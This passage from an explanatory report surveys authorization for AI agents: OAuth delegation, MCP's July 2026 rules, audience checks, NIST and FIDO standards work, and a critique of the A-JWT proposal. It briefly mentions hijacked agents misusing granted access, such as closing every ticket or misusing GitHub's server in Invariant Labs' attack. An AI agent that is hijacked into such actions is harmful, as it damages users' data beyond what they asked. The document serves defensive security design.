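6. The application calls the ticket system with the access token.

The company's policy replaces the ticket system's consent screen. This suits a workplace, where the company usually owns the data, and it removes a common reason for pasting a long-lived API key into an agent's settings.

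The identity provider's part ends at step 3, so later calls don't pass through it. With `tickets.write`, a hijacked agent could close every open ticket. The assertion proves that the employee signed in, but not that they asked for any ticket to be changed. The provider also can't distinguish the planner from the patcher if both use the application's client identifier. If an administrator blocks the connection at noon, an access token issued at 11:55 may still work until it expires, unless the ticket system is also notified.

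The design needs an identity provider that both sides trust. A consumer whose agent deals with a bank and an unrelated shop usually has no such provider.

### MCP's authorization rules of July 2026

MCP is where many agents meet OAuth in practice. The version of 28 July 2026 tightened its authorization rules, but according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* describes the resulting exchange:

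1. The client calls an MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client reads the authorization server's settings and obtains a client identifier.
3. It runs the authorization-code grant with PKCE. Both the authorization request and the token request contain a `resource` parameter that names the MCP server.
4. The user approves, and the authorization server returns a code along with its own identifier, `iss`. When `iss` is present, the client must check it.
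5. The client exchanges the code for a token whose audience is the MCP server.
6. The MCP server checks that the token's audience is itself before it accepts a call.

The audience check prevents one server from using a token at another. If the patcher connects to a malicious MCP server that offers weather reports, that server can't use the token it receives at GitHub's MCP server. The check would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, in which the agent used GitHub's server with access the user had granted it.

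Zuplo lists three registration options in order of preference. A client first uses an identifier it already has from the authorization server. If it has none, it uses a Client ID Metadata Document, a description of itself that it publishes at a web address, and that address serves as its identifier. The last option is dynamic registration, where the client sends its details to the server and receives an identifier immediately. A client that registers this way must state its application type, so that the server can apply different checks to a web application and a program on the user's device. Any credentials it receives are valid only at the authorization server that issued them.

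These methods make it practical for an agent to use a new server without a developer arranging the connection. They identify the client application, but unlike A-JWT, none of them registers a system prompt.

When an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more access, the client can ask the user to authorize another scope. The Agentic AI Foundation says the client should request its earlier scopes again along with the new one. Otherwise, a patcher that asked for `issues:write` could lose the `repo:write` it still needed. But permissions then accumulate, because a patcher that has finished its edits still requests `repo:write` when it asks for access to issues. A designer who cared more about least privilege would let the client give up a scope once the step that needed it was complete.

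Authorization remains optional in MCP. Zuplo reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and VS Code can complete the whole authorization exchange, but that it fails in agent frameworks whose settings accept only a server address and fixed headers.

Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* is collecting evidence of what public servers do. By 3 November 2026, the dataset covered 39 servers and 23 requirements, with observations for 611 of the 897 combinations. Brennenstuhl describes it as an early preview. Many of the observations come from a scanner that reads each server's public metadata. The scanner can show whether a server advertises PKCE, but not whether it rejects a token with the wrong audience, which can only be tested by sending one.

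### NIST, the OpenID Foundation and other bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering requirements. Its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity program, said standards are normally much more mature when the center starts this kind of work.

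NIST is looking first for baseline requirements for identifying an agent, distinguishing it from a person and establishing the delegation. It also wants to apply least privilege and have credentials issued only when needed. Galluzzo warned that the resulting policies must not exhaust people with consent requests. An August post from the center described users who share too many of their own credentials with agents, which can be fixed without a new theory of authorization.

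The OpenID Foundation's main contributions to the designs discussed here are two older standards, OpenID Connect for sign-in and CIBA for approval on another device. Duende Software says a great deal of work on agent identity is under way at the foundation, the IETF and the web standards body W3C.

Standards work on agent payments has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is transferring ownership of AP2 to the alliance and that Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the working group on agent authentication. One of its three areas, "Verifiable User Instructions", covers how users authorize agents without exposing their credentials. AP2 has a much clearer route to adoption than the other designs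 for recording what a user wanted, because the companies that would implement it are taking part in the alliance's work.

Governments face the same gap. At a webinar in November 2026, a World Bank specialist rated existing public systems on the checks that agents require. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* gives her ratings: strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, partial for establishing whom the agent acts for, weak for proving that someone may represent a company, and "to be built" for confirming that a specific action is within the agent's authority. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a focus group on the subject.

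### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Parecki, who argues that agents have mostly accelerated old problems, also co-authored the HTTP signatures proposal, Cross App Access and OAuth 2.1. His position is roughly that companies should fix how they grant, limit and revoke access with the parts they have, and add to those parts where they fall short. Galluzzo said that more of NIST's respondents favored evolving the existing standards than starting afresh.

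Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a service, announced in November 2026, that combines four existing specifications: Client ID Metadata Documents, DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests and CIBA. The service also supports a draft protocol for personal agents that Meta and the AI company Sierra published in October. A shopping agent can place orders without touching payment methods, and an agent that finds a flight overnight can ask the customer to approve the airline, times and total in the morning.

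Without such a service, many companies either block agents or let them sign in with the customer's password, which leaves no record that an agent was involved. Help Net Security reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September and JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from accessing customer accounts directly in October. For these companies, a token that identifies both the customer and the agent would be a large improvement. The article is a product announcement and reports no results from attacks.

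Goswami argues the opposite, that a scope is the wrong unit of permission, and so do Sharma and colleagues. The flight example is partial evidence against this, because the customer approves specific values rather than a general power to buy flights. The shopping example supports it, because permission to place orders covers the wrong product as well as the right one unless the shop also limits the product and price. Existing standards allow such limits, but somebody has to define and fill in the fields for each kind of purchase.

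Goswami's criticism of scopes may be right, but A-JWT, his proposed replacement, still relies on ordinary scopes and so has much the same weakness. PAuth is a more direct test of the argument.

Dick Hardt, the editor of RFC 6749, took a third position. At the June meeting, he said that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", but advised people to keep using it where it does what they want. He was arguing for his own protocol, AAuth, which he said had three deployments and four more on the way. Fletcher, whose criticism was narrower, wanted a better way to represent delegation than the `sub` and `act` claims, perhaps in layers so that simple cases could stay simple.

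The IETF published a successor to OAuth, the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP), as RFC 9635 in 2024. Goswami says GNAP addresses some of OAuth's limitations but lacks agent-specific identity and workflow binding. MCP, AAP and A-JWT all build on OAuth instead, which suggests that existing deployments are a strong deterrent to adopting a new protocol.

According to the IETF minutes, Pieter Kasselman proposed treating the two approaches as work on different timescales. Extensions can help existing deployments soon, while replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade. This order is sensible because separate agent credentials, audience checks and narrower grants would remove several of the patching system's failures now without preventing a later move to permissions based on the task. These measures don't settle Sharma and colleagues' objection, though, and a company that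 adopts them may still have agents that make calls its users don't want.

### A-JWT's claim to align with OAuth

In the abstract of the A-JWT paper, Goswami claims that the design aligns with ongoing discussions of agents in the OAuth community. Those discussions had certainly begun. The IETF (2025) agenda for July 2025 lists a presentation on AI authorization, about two months before the paper appeared. The overlap is uneven:

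| Concern | Related OAuth work | What A-JWT requires in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Drafts on agent identity, client instances and attestation | A registered hash of the prompt, tools and settings |
| Preventing use of a stolen token | DPoP and HTTP Message Signatures | A key for each agent in a process, and a shim that keeps them apart |
| Recording delegation | Token exchange and the seven delegation drafts of June 2026 | A hashed list of agents that the client supplies |
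| Describing the task | Rich Authorization Requests and the idea of a mission | A workflow registered in advance and a token for each step |
| Requesting a token | Existing grants | A new grant type, `agent_checksum` |

The claim is fair as a description of the problems, and A-JWT shares the JWT format and proof of possession with the rest of OAuth. But its distinctive features, the configuration hash and the workflow step, have no obvious counterpart on the group's July 2026 agenda. Goswami describes the delegation assertion as similar in spirit to token exchange, but he replaces the exchange with his own mechanism. An authorization server that supported every adopted OAuth draft would still need agent and workflow registries and the new grant to issue an intent token.

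A shorter draft might fare better. It could keep the separate keys for agents that share one process, which address a specific problem, and build them on DPoP or HTTP Message Signatures without the checksum or the workflow registry. Goswami would still need to raise the proposal on the mailing list and find someone else who intended to deploy it.
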